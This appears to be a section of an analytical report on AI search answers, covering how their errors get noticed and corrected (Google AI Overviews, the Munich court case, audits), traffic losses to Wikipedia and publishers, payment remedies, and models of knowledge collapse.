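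## Who catches the mistakes now, and do they get corrected?

A few lost reports would do little harm if other people were finding the mistakes and companies were correcting them. Several mistakes are documented well enough to show who noticed, what the company did and how long it took.

### People who already know the answer

Google released AI Overviews to everyone in the United States in May 2024, and within about two weeks people were sharing screenshots of strange ones on social media. Google explained two of them in *AI Overviews*, a blog post from the end of that month. The answer to "How many rocks should I eat?" was based on satire that a geological software company had republished on its website. The advice to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza came from a discussion forum.

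People could see that these answers were wrong without opening a source, but it was harder to tell which screenshots were real. Google said many were fake, including some with dangerous advice about smoking during pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars, and encouraged people to run the searches themselves. But the same search can produce a different answer next time, so failing to reproduce a mistake doesn't prove that the screenshot was fake.

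People looking up a medical question are less likely to recognise a wrong answer. On 2 January 2026, the Guardian published an investigation into health advice in AI Overviews, after health groups, charities and professionals raised concerns. According to Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm*, one Overview told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, the opposite of the right advice. Search Engine Journal reports that another listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer, which the chief executive of the Eve Appeal, a cancer charity, called "completely wrong information". Specialists like these can judge such answers without clicking any links.

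Sometimes only the person who wrote the source is likely to notice a mistake. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in April to summarise a research paper that Illingworth had co-written. Claude replied that the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper analysed poems about environmental change from workshops with two community groups. It didn't study memory, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in it. Illingworth admits that the summary would have been convincing if somebody else had written the paper.

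Authors seldom see the mistakes that answer engines make about their work. Illingworth saw this one only because of a request for a summary of that paper. Authors can occasionally search for their own work, but they can't guess every question that might lead an answer engine to it. When someone else reads an invented finding, the author may never hear about it. On an ordinary website, by contrast, authors can see the same text as other readers.

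These cases suggest that people catch more mistakes through prior knowledge (*k* in the earlier model) than by opening links. But they may exaggerate the difference, because only some mistakes become public. People share screenshots of absurd answers, and a charity can get a journalist's attention. A reader who opens a link, notices that the answer left out a condition and presses a feedback button may leave no public record.

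### From complaint to correction

Google responded to the 2024 screenshots with more than a dozen technical changes. It got better at detecting nonsensical questions, drew less on satire, relied less on forum posts where they could lead to misleading advice, and stopped showing Overviews for some kinds of search. Google said it looks for changes that will improve many answers, including answers to questions nobody has asked yet, rather than just fixing queries one by one. Such a change could do far more good than correcting a web page, which fixes only that page.

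Google's response to the Guardian was narrower, at least in public. The newspaper had found that Overviews gave normal ranges for liver tests without accounting for factors such as age and sex, so people with abnormal results might think they were healthy. On 11 January, nine days after its first story, the Guardian reported that Google had removed the Overviews for two searches about these ranges. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) confirms that both were gone by the following Tuesday.

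Slightly different wordings could still bring up an Overview, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*. Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* (2026) reports that Google told the Guardian it doesn't comment on individual removals and focuses on broad improvements. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Google fixed the fault behind the liver answers or only withheld two of them. Removing an Overview also doesn't help people who have already read it and decided their results were normal.

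Both of these responses followed bad publicity. A complaint from two Munich publishers shows what can happen without it. The dates come from the regional court's judgment in their case, LG München I (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 January | Somebody searches for the publishers' online shop together with the German word for "scam". The Overview begins "Yes" and calls the business known for dubious practices. |
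| 26 January | Another search brings up a similar answer. |
| 2 February | The publishers' lawyers complain by letter and email. Google replies that it can't process complaints sent to that email address, so they use its online form. |
| 10 February | A new search still brings up a similar answer. |
| 24 February | Google asks for more information. |
| 23 April | The court holds a hearing. |
| 28 May | The court bans Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. |

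The Overview had mixed up the publishers with unrelated companies. Its first listed source, a law firm's warning about one of those companies, didn't mention the publishers. A reader or anyone at Google who opened that page could have become suspicious. The court found that Google could have compared the Overview with its sources without contacting anybody, but hadn't done so even after the complaint.

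By the time of the judgment, Google was showing different Overviews, including one that warned readers not to confuse the business with the dubious company. Google credited machine learning for the change and argued that the publishers no longer needed an injunction. The court disagreed, because the answers varied and the old claims might come back. The publishers got an enforceable ban 115 days after their first complaint, although the false answer had disappeared sooner.

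Google also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that the Overview made sense on its own and gave readers no reason to check it. It added that Overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. Google repeated its argument in June, telling the technology site The Decoder that "people can dig deeper and verify" (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). But people click on cited links too rarely for Google to count on them to find its mistakes.

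The ruling is preliminary, and *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google was set to appeal. The ruling also shows how much work a complaint can take. The court didn't ban the claim that the publishers worked with a particular debt collector, because they hadn't shown that it was false.

American cases have moved more slowly. PPC Land reports that the activist Robby Starbuck sued Google for $15 million in October 2025 over false AI-generated statements. Nine months later, in July 2026, Google lost its attempt to have the case dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling settled only that the case could continue.

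Lawsuits can also correct only some kinds of mistakes. A company that loses customers because an Overview calls it a scam has both a reason to sue and someone to sue. An Overview that recommends the wrong herbicide doesn't damage anyone's reputation, and the lawn owner may never work out why the grass died.

### Why a web page is easier to correct

A web page has an owner, and its text stays the same until somebody changes it. A reader can quote an error, send the owner a link and check later whether it has been fixed. Wikipedia also keeps a public history of each article's edits and a page where people can argue about them. If an editor removes a false claim and someone puts it back, other editors can see both changes.

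The Munich publishers had none of this and had to use emailed copies and a printout of a results page to prove what the Overviews had contained. The court did not decide whether Google could plead ignorance of what its own search engine had displayed. Anyone who wants to complain about an Overview should therefore save a copy first.

Correcting the source wouldn't have helped the publishers either, because the law firm's article contained no false claim about them. The court worried that people in this position would have no remedy if search companies had to act only on obvious violations. PPC Land describes this as a gap that no one but Google could fill, because the false claim existed only in Google's answer.

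Reporting a mistake with a feedback button is quicker than going through a lawyer, but the report is private. The next reader can't see that somebody has objected, as they might on a Wikipedia discussion page, so the mistake looks just as trustworthy as before. Outsiders also can't easily judge how well feedback buttons work. In the 2024 post, Google said it was monitoring feedback and outside reports, and had found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with Overviews.

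That figure covers potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise prohibited content. It is not an error rate or a count of complaints, and audits have found ordinary factual mistakes far more often. To judge how well feedback works, outsiders would need to know how many reports Google receives, how many are right, and how many lead to a lasting change. Such data would also make it easier to test the guess in the earlier model that 1% of people who notice a mistake report it.

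### Could a few auditors replace millions of readers?

It may not matter much whether most readers check answers if a few professionals can find the important mistakes. The company behind an answer engine can correct an answer for everybody, and professionals are better placed than most readers to get it to do so. AlgorithmWatch, which tested chatbots' answers about German state elections in 2024, reports that it substantially improved Microsoft Copilot's safeguards against election misinformation in German. If so, a small team made Copilot more reliable for everyone who asked it about elections in German, including people who never checked its answers.

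Auditors can also detect patterns that don't show up in a single answer. Illingworth cites a 2025 study that compared 4,900 AI summaries with their scientific source texts. Most of the ten models drew broader conclusions than the texts did. Someone reading one summary might notice that it goes too far, but they wouldn't know whether the model does this often. Developers can work on the problem once they know about it. In a 2026 study that Illingworth also cites, extra instructions reduced a related fault, describing correlation as causation.

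Giving an answer engine better source material can prevent some mistakes. Democracy Works compiles US voting information with state and local election officials and monitors it for changes. This information is now available directly in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). When a registration deadline changes, an update from Democracy Works could correct the answer for every voter who asks ChatGPT about it, including those who would never have visited an election office's website.

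But auditors can test only a tiny share of answers. Suppose they check 3,000 answers chosen at random and recognise every mistake. If one answer in 1,000 contains a certain fault, they have a 95% chance of finding it. If one in 100,000 does, the chance is 3%. Yet if the engine gives a billion answers a day, an invented but plausible number, the rarer fault would appear in 10,000 of them.

Under the earlier model's assumptions, if 28% of those 10,000 people open a source, at least one of them will probably report the fault on the first day. If only 1% do, the chance of a report still reaches 78% over a month. Readers check answers carelessly, but they are there every day and ask about everything. For their reports to help, somebody at the company has to pick out the right complaint and recognise that it is part of a pattern.

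Real auditors usually test subjects where mistakes could be dangerous or politically important, rather than choosing answers at random. This is sensible but leaves gaps. Few auditors would think to search for a Munich publisher's online shop and the word "scam", for example. Even on elections, where ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) evaluates the accuracy and sourcing of AI answers, much remains untested. States United's *AI and Elections* explains that the rules and deadlines differ between the 50 states and thousands of local jurisdictions, and change from one election to the next.

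Testing a subject can also change which mistakes companies try to fix. Campbell Brown, who runs the audit company Forum AI, hoped its test of news answers would encourage developers to prioritise news as they do maths and coding, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). That would help people asking about the news but might do nothing for people asking about other subjects, such as lawns, and an audit of news answers wouldn't show whether those other answers had improved.

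Auditors and companies also need information from each other. AlgorithmWatch had much less success with chatbots other than Copilot because it couldn't get enough data. In response to Forum AI's results, Anthropic said it would welcome the chance to review the underlying data. An overall error rate can embarrass a company, but its engineers need to see the chatbot's actual answers to work out what went wrong.

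A company could itself compare every claim with the cited pages before showing an answer, much as Xu and colleagues did afterwards. This check could have caught the false claims about the Munich publishers, which appeared in none of the linked pages. It wouldn't have caught the answer about eating rocks, because the satirical page contained that advice.

People outside the company still help find mistakes like that one, and they help professionals decide where to look. The Guardian began its health investigation after charities and others raised concerns. Google had tested Overviews extensively before launch, including by trying to make them fail, but admitted afterwards that "there's nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature". Those users asked questions Google hadn't anticipated and shared the ridiculous answers. People can still do both without opening a source.

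## Do publishers and volunteer sites produce less when visits fall?

Auditors, charities and journalists need better information to show that an answer is wrong, and somebody has to produce that information. Suppose a newspaper's gardening column tests lawn herbicides every spring. If fewer people visit the column, the newspaper may earn less from it and cancel the tests, or it may find the money elsewhere. The field experiments on Google Search give strong evidence that visits fall. There is much less evidence that income or volunteering falls as a result, and very little about what sites have stopped publishing.

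### How many visits has Wikipedia lost?

Wikipedia publishes daily view counts for every article and has editions in many languages, so researchers can compare readers who had AI Overviews with readers who mostly didn't. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses this comparison to estimate how many visits the English edition lost because of Overviews.

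The April version of the paper covers 52,262 English articles and the same articles in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. Google began testing Overviews in the United States in March 2024 but didn't launch them in India, Indonesia, Japan or Brazil until 15 August. The researchers took the change in views of the English articles between those dates and subtracted the change in views of the other editions. This method, difference-in-differences, assumes that views of all the editions would have changed in the same way without Overviews. They estimated that Overviews reduced views of the English articles by about 15%.

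The current version, dated 27 October 2026, reports that visits from search engines to the English edition fell by 5.45% compared with the German edition and by 4.82% compared with the French one. In September, *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) had already reported a figure of about 5%.

The two versions measure different things. The 15% is the fall in all page views, including those from people who followed a link from another article, while the 5% is the fall in visits from search engines, the visits an Overview can most directly prevent. The result also depends heavily on the comparison language, since a check against the Japanese edition gave a fall of 16.53%.

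Much of the 15% came from subtracting numbers of views instead of percentages. Average daily views of an English article fell from 1,458 to 1,216, a loss of 242 views, or 17%. Articles in the other four editions lost only about 21 views, but this was about 14% of their much smaller starting figure. Subtracting 21 from 242 leaves 221 views, which is 15% of the English starting figure. If views of English articles had also fallen by 14%, with no effect from Overviews, the same method would still have given a fall of about 12%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan counted views because publishers' income depends on them. When they compared percentage changes as a check, the estimated fall was only 3.5%.

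Southern reports that Google disputes the referral metric. A website can tell where a visitor came from only if the browser passes that information on, so referral counts can be incomplete. But this would distort the comparison only if how often browsers pass it on had changed differently for English readers than for German and French ones.

Three things may explain why even 5% is far below the 38% drop in clicks in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. That drop was only for searches with an Overview, English Wikipedia has many readers in countries that got Overviews later, and Overviews often link to it. In the sample that Xu and colleagues collected, it received 4.4% of all citations, more than any other site except YouTube.

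The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, reported that page views by people were 8% lower between March and August 2025 than in the same months of 2024, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. The Foundation can't count people exactly, because some bots imitate them. A surge of visits from Brazil in May turned out to be bots.

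Search engines send Wikipedia 70% to 80% of its traffic, according to industry estimates, so a 5% fall in visits from search would reduce the total by about 4%, roughly half of the 8% decline the Foundation reported. The two figures cover different periods and editions, but the comparison suggests that Overviews may not explain the whole decline.

### Has Wikipedia lost volunteers?

In 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*, the Wikimedia Foundation warns that with fewer visits, "fewer volunteers may grow and enrich the content" and fewer people may donate. The warning is plausible because people usually read Wikipedia before they start editing it, though the Foundation depends on donations and so has a reason to emphasise the danger. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research by Zhang and Zhu showing that the size of Wikipedia's audience can affect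 how much people contribute, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan didn't estimate whether AI Overviews had this effect.

The number of Wikipedia editors hasn't clearly fallen so far. In Techdirt's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia’s Volunteers* (2026), Ryan McGrady, a researcher and longtime volunteer, writes that the English edition has had about 40,000 contributors since 2010. It grew from 1 million articles in 2006 to 7 million in May 2025, or about 175 for each contributor.

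The number of administrators, who can delete articles and block users, has fallen from almost 1,800 in 2011 to just over 800. This decline began 13 years before Google launched Overviews, so they can't have started it. McGrady studied two decades of moderation records and found that volunteers had changed their behaviour in ways that seem to protect the quality of articles but make it harder to recruit and keep newcomers. If the number of editors does fall in the next few years, it will be hard to tell how much of the fall is due to lost readers and how much to these changes in behaviour.

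Even if the number of editors holds steady, they could correct mistakes more slowly, because they have more articles to look after and now also have to deal with poor text written by AI. A study could compare articles that have lost many readers with similar articles that have lost few. If losing readers leads to fewer corrections, false statements should last longer in the articles that lost many.

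### Did people stop asking questions in public?

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The number of questions there fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, according to a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, cited in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026). ChatGPT answered from its training at the time, so it didn't send people to the pages it had learned from.

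Some of the missing questions had probably been asked before, in which case little was lost. More is lost when a question about a fault in new software isn't posted on Stack Overflow, where other programmers could have voted down a wrong answer or posted a better one for everyone who later searched for the same fault.

The loss would be smaller if programmers had moved to another public forum. A study by Burtch, Lee and Chen found no comparable fall on the discussion site Reddit and suggested that stronger social ties among its users had protected it. This shows that Reddit kept its own discussions, but it doesn't show that the discussions Stack Overflow lost moved there.

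Estimates of this kind can easily mistake an earlier trend for an effect of ChatGPT. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compares 26 Reddit communities where people seek information with 90 hobby communities of similar size, for the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. It then repeats the analysis for 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT couldn't have had any effect. The two groups were already diverging before the launch, at rates comparable to every published estimate of ChatGPT's effect. The largest fall after the launch was 18%, in communities for casual curiosity, and it matched the earlier trend.

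The researchers checked whether AI-written posts had hidden a drop in questions from people. They ran AI-text detectors on 274,411 posts and found that the share written by AI rose 2 to 3 percentage points more in the informational communities than in the hobby ones. That difference would have had to be 5.1 points to hide even the smallest decline that earlier studies had reported for Reddit.

AI Overviews may even have helped Reddit. Google's policies keep sexually explicit communities out of Overviews, though its ordinary results still list them. Zhang and colleagues compared these communities with the rest of Reddit, using data on 105,012 communities from January 2024 to July 2025. After Overviews spread to six more countries in August 2024, daily comments in the other communities rose 12.0% relative to the explicit ones, and the number of people commenting rose 12.4%. They found no clear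 effect on the number of new posts.

The gains were more than twice as large in communities where people share opinions and experiences as in communities about facts. Zhang and colleagues argue that a summary can replace a page that gives the capital of France but not a discussion of what it's like to live in Paris, so seeing the summary makes people want to read the discussion. After Google launched the more conversational AI Mode, the experience-based communities lost this advantage in comments, and their advantage in the number of people commenting shrank by 59%.

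The drift between communities is a reason for caution here too, because anything else that helped ordinary communities more than explicit ones after August 2024 would look like an effect of Overviews. If the effect is real, it helps some kinds of checking but not others. More people may describe how a herbicide worked on their own lawn, which could expose bad advice, but reference pages with the correct dose benefit less from discussion elsewhere.

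### What have publishers lost?

Commercial publishers have more to lose than volunteers because many earn money from each visit. They have also published some of the most alarming figures. *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) takes several of these figures from a column in The Verge, a technology site whose owner, Penske Media, has sued Google.

| Figure | What it measures | Who produced it |
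|---|---|---|
| Down by as much as 89% | Click-through rates in 2025 | DMG Media, owner of the Daily Mail, in evidence to the UK competition regulator |
| Down by 1% to 25% | Traffic from Google to 19 publishers, May to June 2025 | Digital Content Next, a trade association for publishers |
| Down from 44% to 35.5% | Google search's share of New York Times traffic over three years | Similarweb, which sells traffic data |
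| "Relatively stable" | Total clicks from Google Search to websites over a year | Google |

The 89% is DMG Media's largest fall, not its average, and it measures click-through rate rather than total visits. DMG gave the figure to a regulator that could impose rules on Google. The trade association also represents companies that want better terms from Google, while Google has the opposite interest. Losses varied widely among the association's members, and some had lost almost nothing.

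The New York Times figure is hard to interpret because it is a share. If visits from everywhere else stayed the same, visits from Google fell by about 30%. But if visits from Google stayed the same, visits from elsewhere rose by about 43%, which would be good for the newspaper.

Many of these declines also began before AI Overviews existed. Pixel Envy's *The Unknown Effect of Google A.I. Overviews on Search Traffic* describes a Wall Street Journal report of steep falls in search traffic to Business Insider and the Washington Post between 2022 and 2025, but Google launched Overviews only in 2024. Overviews sometimes replace a featured snippet and sometimes appear alongside one, so their effect is hard to isolate in traffic data. In DataReportal's *Digital 2025*, the research firm Kepios found that 36 of the 50 largest information websites had fewer monthly visits in 2025 than in March 2022.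 Changes in the news, social media and chatbots may all have contributed.

The click experiments don't depend on publishers' or Google's figures, but they can't show how much traffic any single publisher lost or what it did next.

### From lost visits to lost pages

Advertising is the clearest link between visits and income. Xu and colleagues found visible advertisements on 50.6% of the pages that Overviews cited. The true share is higher, because they counted every link to a social media or video site as having no advertisements. The measured share was 60% for sport and 63% for hobbies and leisure, but only 28% for health and 29% for law and government.

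Losing visits could hurt health and legal sites too. Xu and colleagues point out that many good ones depend on subscriptions or sales, so they need visitors. Others probably belong to hospitals and government agencies, whose budgets don't depend on page visits. An official page about liver tests is therefore less likely to disappear than an independent review of lawnmowers.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a thousand page views earn a publisher between $8.50 and $24.28 at typical advertising prices. They assume that a page shows 3.7 advertisements that people actually see and that the publisher keeps 70% of what advertisers pay. Agarwal and Sen found that an Overview removes about 230 clicks per thousand searches. If each of those visitors would have viewed one page, and half of the pages carry advertisements, websites together lose roughly $1 to $3 for every thousand searches with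 an Overview.

That is a small amount per search, but a site that loses a million page views a month would lose $8,500 to $24,000, which could pay for at least one reporter. The site wouldn't necessarily let a reporter go, though. It might first cut its rewrites of other outlets' stories, or it might cut investigations, which cost far more and may attract no more visitors. The advertising estimate doesn't show which is more likely.

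Owners of some small independent websites told Bloomberg that AI Overviews had forced them to close or to find new ways of reaching readers. These accounts are the most direct evidence that pages are disappearing. But the owners may not know exactly why they lost visitors, and their accounts don't show how much of the lost material was original or whether other sites still cover the same subjects.

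A publisher can also keep its income while making its pages less useful for checking AI answers. Abu-Fadel reports that some publishers are putting more effort into subscriptions, newsletters and social media. In Columbia Journalism Review, Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, says publishers need new strategies because Google is becoming an answer engine. If more articles end up behind paywalls, the reporting will still exist, but fewer readers will be able to compare it with an AI answer. So far, paywalls are rare among cited pages. Xu and colleagues found them on 262, less than 1%.

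### Would AI companies pay for original work?

AI companies could replace some of the lost income by paying for the material they use. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) models what would happen if they did. In the model, an AI company first sets a price for training material, and creators then decide how much effort to put into their work. If the company can take the material for free, creators have little reason to put in much. But giving creators strong legal rights doesn't solve the problem, even if negotiating costs nothing, because the company has few or no rivals and can offer less than the work is worth to society.

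Suppose each hour that a gardener spends testing herbicides is worth $100 to the AI company and its users. The gardener would do the first hour for $10, the second for $20, and so on, since each one is harder to fit in. Ideally, the gardener would work for ten hours, because any further hour would cost more than it is worth. But if the company pays the same rate for every hour, paying $100 would leave it with no profit. It makes the most, $250, by paying $50. The gardener then works for only five hours, so half of the worthwhile testing isn't done.

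The shortfall is worse for more original creators, which Dai and colleagues call the "originality penalty". Different people's work overlaps, so a company that buys one lawn guide also gets part of what is in the others. The company prefers material that represents the rest, and the price it pays for the most original work falls furthest below that work's value to society. This reverses the usual market pattern, in which scarce things are expensive.

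Original work is also the most useful for catching mistakes. Ten lawn guides that copy the same herbicide label will all match an AI answer that copies it too. A page by somebody who tried the herbicide on several kinds of grass could show that the label is wrong.

Dai and colleagues haven't tested the model on real creators. The model also describes buying material for training, whereas an answer engine looks up pages each time it answers a question. If only one page contains a fact, the page's owner may be in a stronger position than the model implies. But that advantage may not last, because other sites can repeat the fact as soon as it's published.

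To solve the problem, Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that negotiates with the AI company on behalf of all creators. It would divide the money according to how much each creator's work adds, so original work would earn more. In the model, this leads creators to put in the ideal amount of effort. However, it works only if the intermediary knows what each contribution is worth. An intermediary that paid by the number of visits, for example, might favour material that is already common. Dai and colleagues present the proposal as a starting point rather than a finished policy.

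### What would the remedies do for checking?

Abu-Fadel reports that Google expanded its opt-out from AI Overviews and AI Mode under pressure from UK regulators. In spring 2026, the period Xu and colleagues studied, the available opt-out controls also affected how publishers' pages appeared in ordinary search, which was a drawback for publishers who wanted to use them.

Opting out is still unattractive for a site acting alone. An estimated 21% of clicks to the one site that tested opting out had come from AI features, Southern reported. Google can also write the same Overview from other sites' pages, so visitors who would have stopped at the Overview still do. Radsch argues that letting publishers opt out one at a time will therefore do little to reverse the damage.

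Opting out could even make answers harder to check. If the university from the lawn example opts out, Google may rely on the herbicide company's page instead. The answer then gets worse and no longer links to the university's page, which could have exposed the problem. That page stays online, but opting out brings in no money to update it.

Opting out would be more powerful if many sites did it together. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue that bargaining collectively is the only way for most producers of information to get a fair price. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so in a competitive market its price falls towards zero, however much it cost to produce. A large group of journalists or researchers could refuse to supply it for that price. Competitors that agree on terms may be breaking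 competition law, so Vincent and colleagues want governments to clarify when such bargaining is legal.

Publishers also take a risk if they withhold content together. Zhang and colleagues cite research finding that people in Spain read about 20% less news after Google News closed there in December 2014, because the service had been helping them find articles. The loss might be smaller this time, since an AI Overview is more likely than a list of headlines to replace a visit, but publishers can't be sure until they try.

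Payments could support original work even if nobody clicks through to it. Google says about 400 publishers are in a pilot scheme to license news to its AI products, according to Abu-Fadel. They include the Washington Post, CNN, Axios and the Financial Times. Google is also reportedly testing payments for content used in Overviews and AI Mode. This money could help large news organisations keep reporters, but it would do less for a specialist gardening site outside the scheme, and publishers may spend it on something other than reporting.

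The Wikimedia Foundation also charges AI companies such as Google and Meta for their heavy use of Wikipedia's articles and limits access for some bots, according to *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026). The fees can make up for lost donations, but volunteers write and correct the articles without pay. If fewer people become editors because they never visit the site, the Foundation can't simply use the money to hire replacements.

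Another Google scheme, Offerwall, lets publishers earn money through their readers rather than from AI companies. Publishers can ask readers to pay a small fee, watch an advertisement or fill in a survey before opening an article. Google says it tested this with more than a thousand publishers, but Columbia Journalism Review notes that Google gave no data showing success and that publishers had tried similar ideas before with little success. Each extra step also makes people less likely to open an article just to check one sentence.

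Courts and regulators could force Google to offer publishers better terms. In September 2025, the US judge Amit Mehta, who had found that Google illegally monopolised search, declined to require Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI products. No publisher had testified about Google's existing opt-outs, and Mehta wrote that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it". He has also dismissed competition claims against Google by Penske Media and the education company Chegg, and rejected a proposed class action by newspapers in Arkansas.

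Radsch argues that Agarwal and Sen's experiment now provides the missing evidence. It came too late for the case in which Mehta made that remark, but the European Commission and the competition authorities of the UK, Brazil and India are examining Google's AI search and its effect on publishers. The experiment measured clicks, though, so it doesn't show that publishers have cut their reporting. To show that, regulators would need publishers' accounts and staffing records, including those of publishers that lost visits but cut nothing.

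A competition authority may not need that evidence, since it can act if Google is unfairly using its power over search, even if no reporting has disappeared. But the reason for acting will affect the remedy. A fine goes to the government and does not fund reporting. An order to pay publishers per click or citation would reward whatever Google's systems already show, which might be a rewrite of someone else's herbicide trial.

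## Will future AI systems have worse material to learn from?

Answer engines retrieve pages that people wrote, and developers train new models on many of the same pages. If publishers and volunteers write less, later AI systems could have less to learn from, and readers would have less to check answers against. Evidence that people are writing less is still limited, so much of the work on this question is theoretical.

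### How good advice could run down shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) starts from the idea that people often produce public knowledge as a by-product of solving their own problems. Someone with a patchy lawn, for example, reads about weeds, tries a herbicide and finds out what works on their own grass. They also learn something about herbicides in general, and a little of that reaches other people through a forum post or a chat with a neighbour. The paper calls the private answer context-specific knowledge and the shared part general knowledge. In the model, a good decision needs both.

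With AI advice about that particular lawn, the owner gets the answer they need without the work. They do less reading and testing, and they never write the forum post. The owner isn't being unreasonable, because most of the post's benefit would have gone to strangers.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, restate the model in a simpler form:

G' = (1 − δ)G + λe(a, G)

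- *G* is the stock of general knowledge now, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *G'* is the stock one period later, say a year.
- *δ* is the share of the stock that goes out of date each year.
- *e* is the average effort people put into finding things out. It depends on *a*, the accuracy of AI advice (also from 0 to 1), and on *G*, because effort achieves more when there is more general knowledge to build on.
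- *λ* is the amount that each unit of effort adds to the stock.

The stock of knowledge, G, is steady when new knowledge replaces what goes out of date, so δG = λe. As an invented example, suppose δ and λ are both 0.1 and effort, e, equals 1 − a, where a is the accuracy of AI advice. Without AI, effort is 1 and the stock stays at 1, losing and gaining 0.1 a year. If AI advice has an accuracy of 0.4, effort drops to 0.6 and the stock settles at 0.6, losing and gaining 0.06 a year.

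Now suppose people give up once the stock falls below 0.3, because they no longer know enough to make sense of what they find. With an accuracy of 0.8, effort is 0.2 and the stock sinks towards 0.2. After 20 years it falls below 0.3, people give up, and the remaining stock decays towards zero, which is called knowledge collapse.

The table adds a value for people's decisions, which is the stock of general knowledge multiplied by the quality of the specific answer. That quality is 0.2 without AI and rises to 1 with perfect advice. The table leaves out the value of the time people save.

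| Accuracy of AI advice | General knowledge in the long run | Quality of the specific answer | Value of decisions in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.84 | 0 |

People do best here with fairly inaccurate advice, but they would take a long time to find that out. When advice with an accuracy of 0.8 first arrives, the stock is still 1, so decisions are worth 0.84, four times as much as without AI. For 22 years, decisions stay better than they were without AI.

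The original model derives effort from its burden and rewards instead of assuming a cut-off. A self-reinforcing collapse is possible only if effort responds very strongly, falling by more than 4% when the reward for a little extra effort falls by 1%. In that case, if the accuracy of the advice is below a certain threshold, a society that starts with plenty of general knowledge keeps much of it, while one that starts with too little loses it all. Above the threshold, every society loses all its general knowledge.

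If effort responds less strongly, general knowledge settles at a lower level but doesn't collapse, however accurate the advice is. Even then, under a technical assumption, welfare is highest when accuracy is limited. Once advice is good, improving it helps people only slightly, while each further loss of general knowledge does more damage because less of it remains.

Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that a regulator might want to make AI advice less accurate by adding noise to it. If the stock of general knowledge had already run low, the regulator would first suppress the advice completely while people rebuilt the stock. Kallel and El Louadi reply that no developer has a reason to make its own product worse, and that countries would struggle to agree on a limit or enforce one. Pooling people's general knowledge more effectively is a more practical remedy. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model,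 it always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely.

Answer engines do some of that pooling. When an Overview explains how herbicides work, it spreads general knowledge, which is a benefit in the model. When a chatbot recommends a product from a photograph of one lawn, its advice is the kind that discourages effort. In an extension of the model, AI does both, and general knowledge still declines as long as the pooling doesn't improve too quickly compared with the advice. The model therefore applies better to personalised chatbots than to a paragraph at the top of a search page.

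### What the model may be missing

The threat of collapse depends on how strongly people's effort to learn responds to good machine answers, which no one has measured. Kallel and El Louadi expect the response to vary a lot. Doctors and engineers have licences, reputations and legal duties to protect, so they probably won't stop learning because a machine gives good answers, but somebody looking up a lawn problem has no such reason to keep learning.

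The basic model also leaves out any general knowledge that AI itself adds. Kallel and El Louadi point to AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are now part of what biologists know. They include AI's contribution as an extra term in the equation. In the invented example, a contribution of 0.02 a year would be enough to prevent the collapse at an accuracy of 0.8. The stock would settle at 0.4, where people's effort and AI would each add 0.02 a year, replacing the 0.04 that goes out of date.

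AI has also added to mathematics. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Fawzi and colleagues in which an AI system discovered faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers). They also cite AI systems that prove theorems using proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a proof. Once a computer has checked results like these, they are new general knowledge that anyone can build on.

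It's doubtful that this success carries over to news and local facts. Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish fields where a machine can check its own output, such as games and formal proofs, from fields where checking is slow or expensive. To find out whether a herbicide kills a certain grass, somebody has to spray it and wait, and to find out why a council changed its plans, somebody may have to ask a councillor. AI can help where a record already exists, for example by going through hours of council video that no reporter has time to watch, but it can't work out from other text what was said in an unrecorded conversation.

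Theorems also last. A proof from 2026 will still be correct in 2126, so δ is close to zero and proofs accumulate even if they are added slowly. Voting deadlines, prices and opening hours go out of date quickly, so δ is high and maintaining the stock takes constant effort. So mathematics, where AI can most easily add knowledge, is also where knowledge needs the least upkeep.

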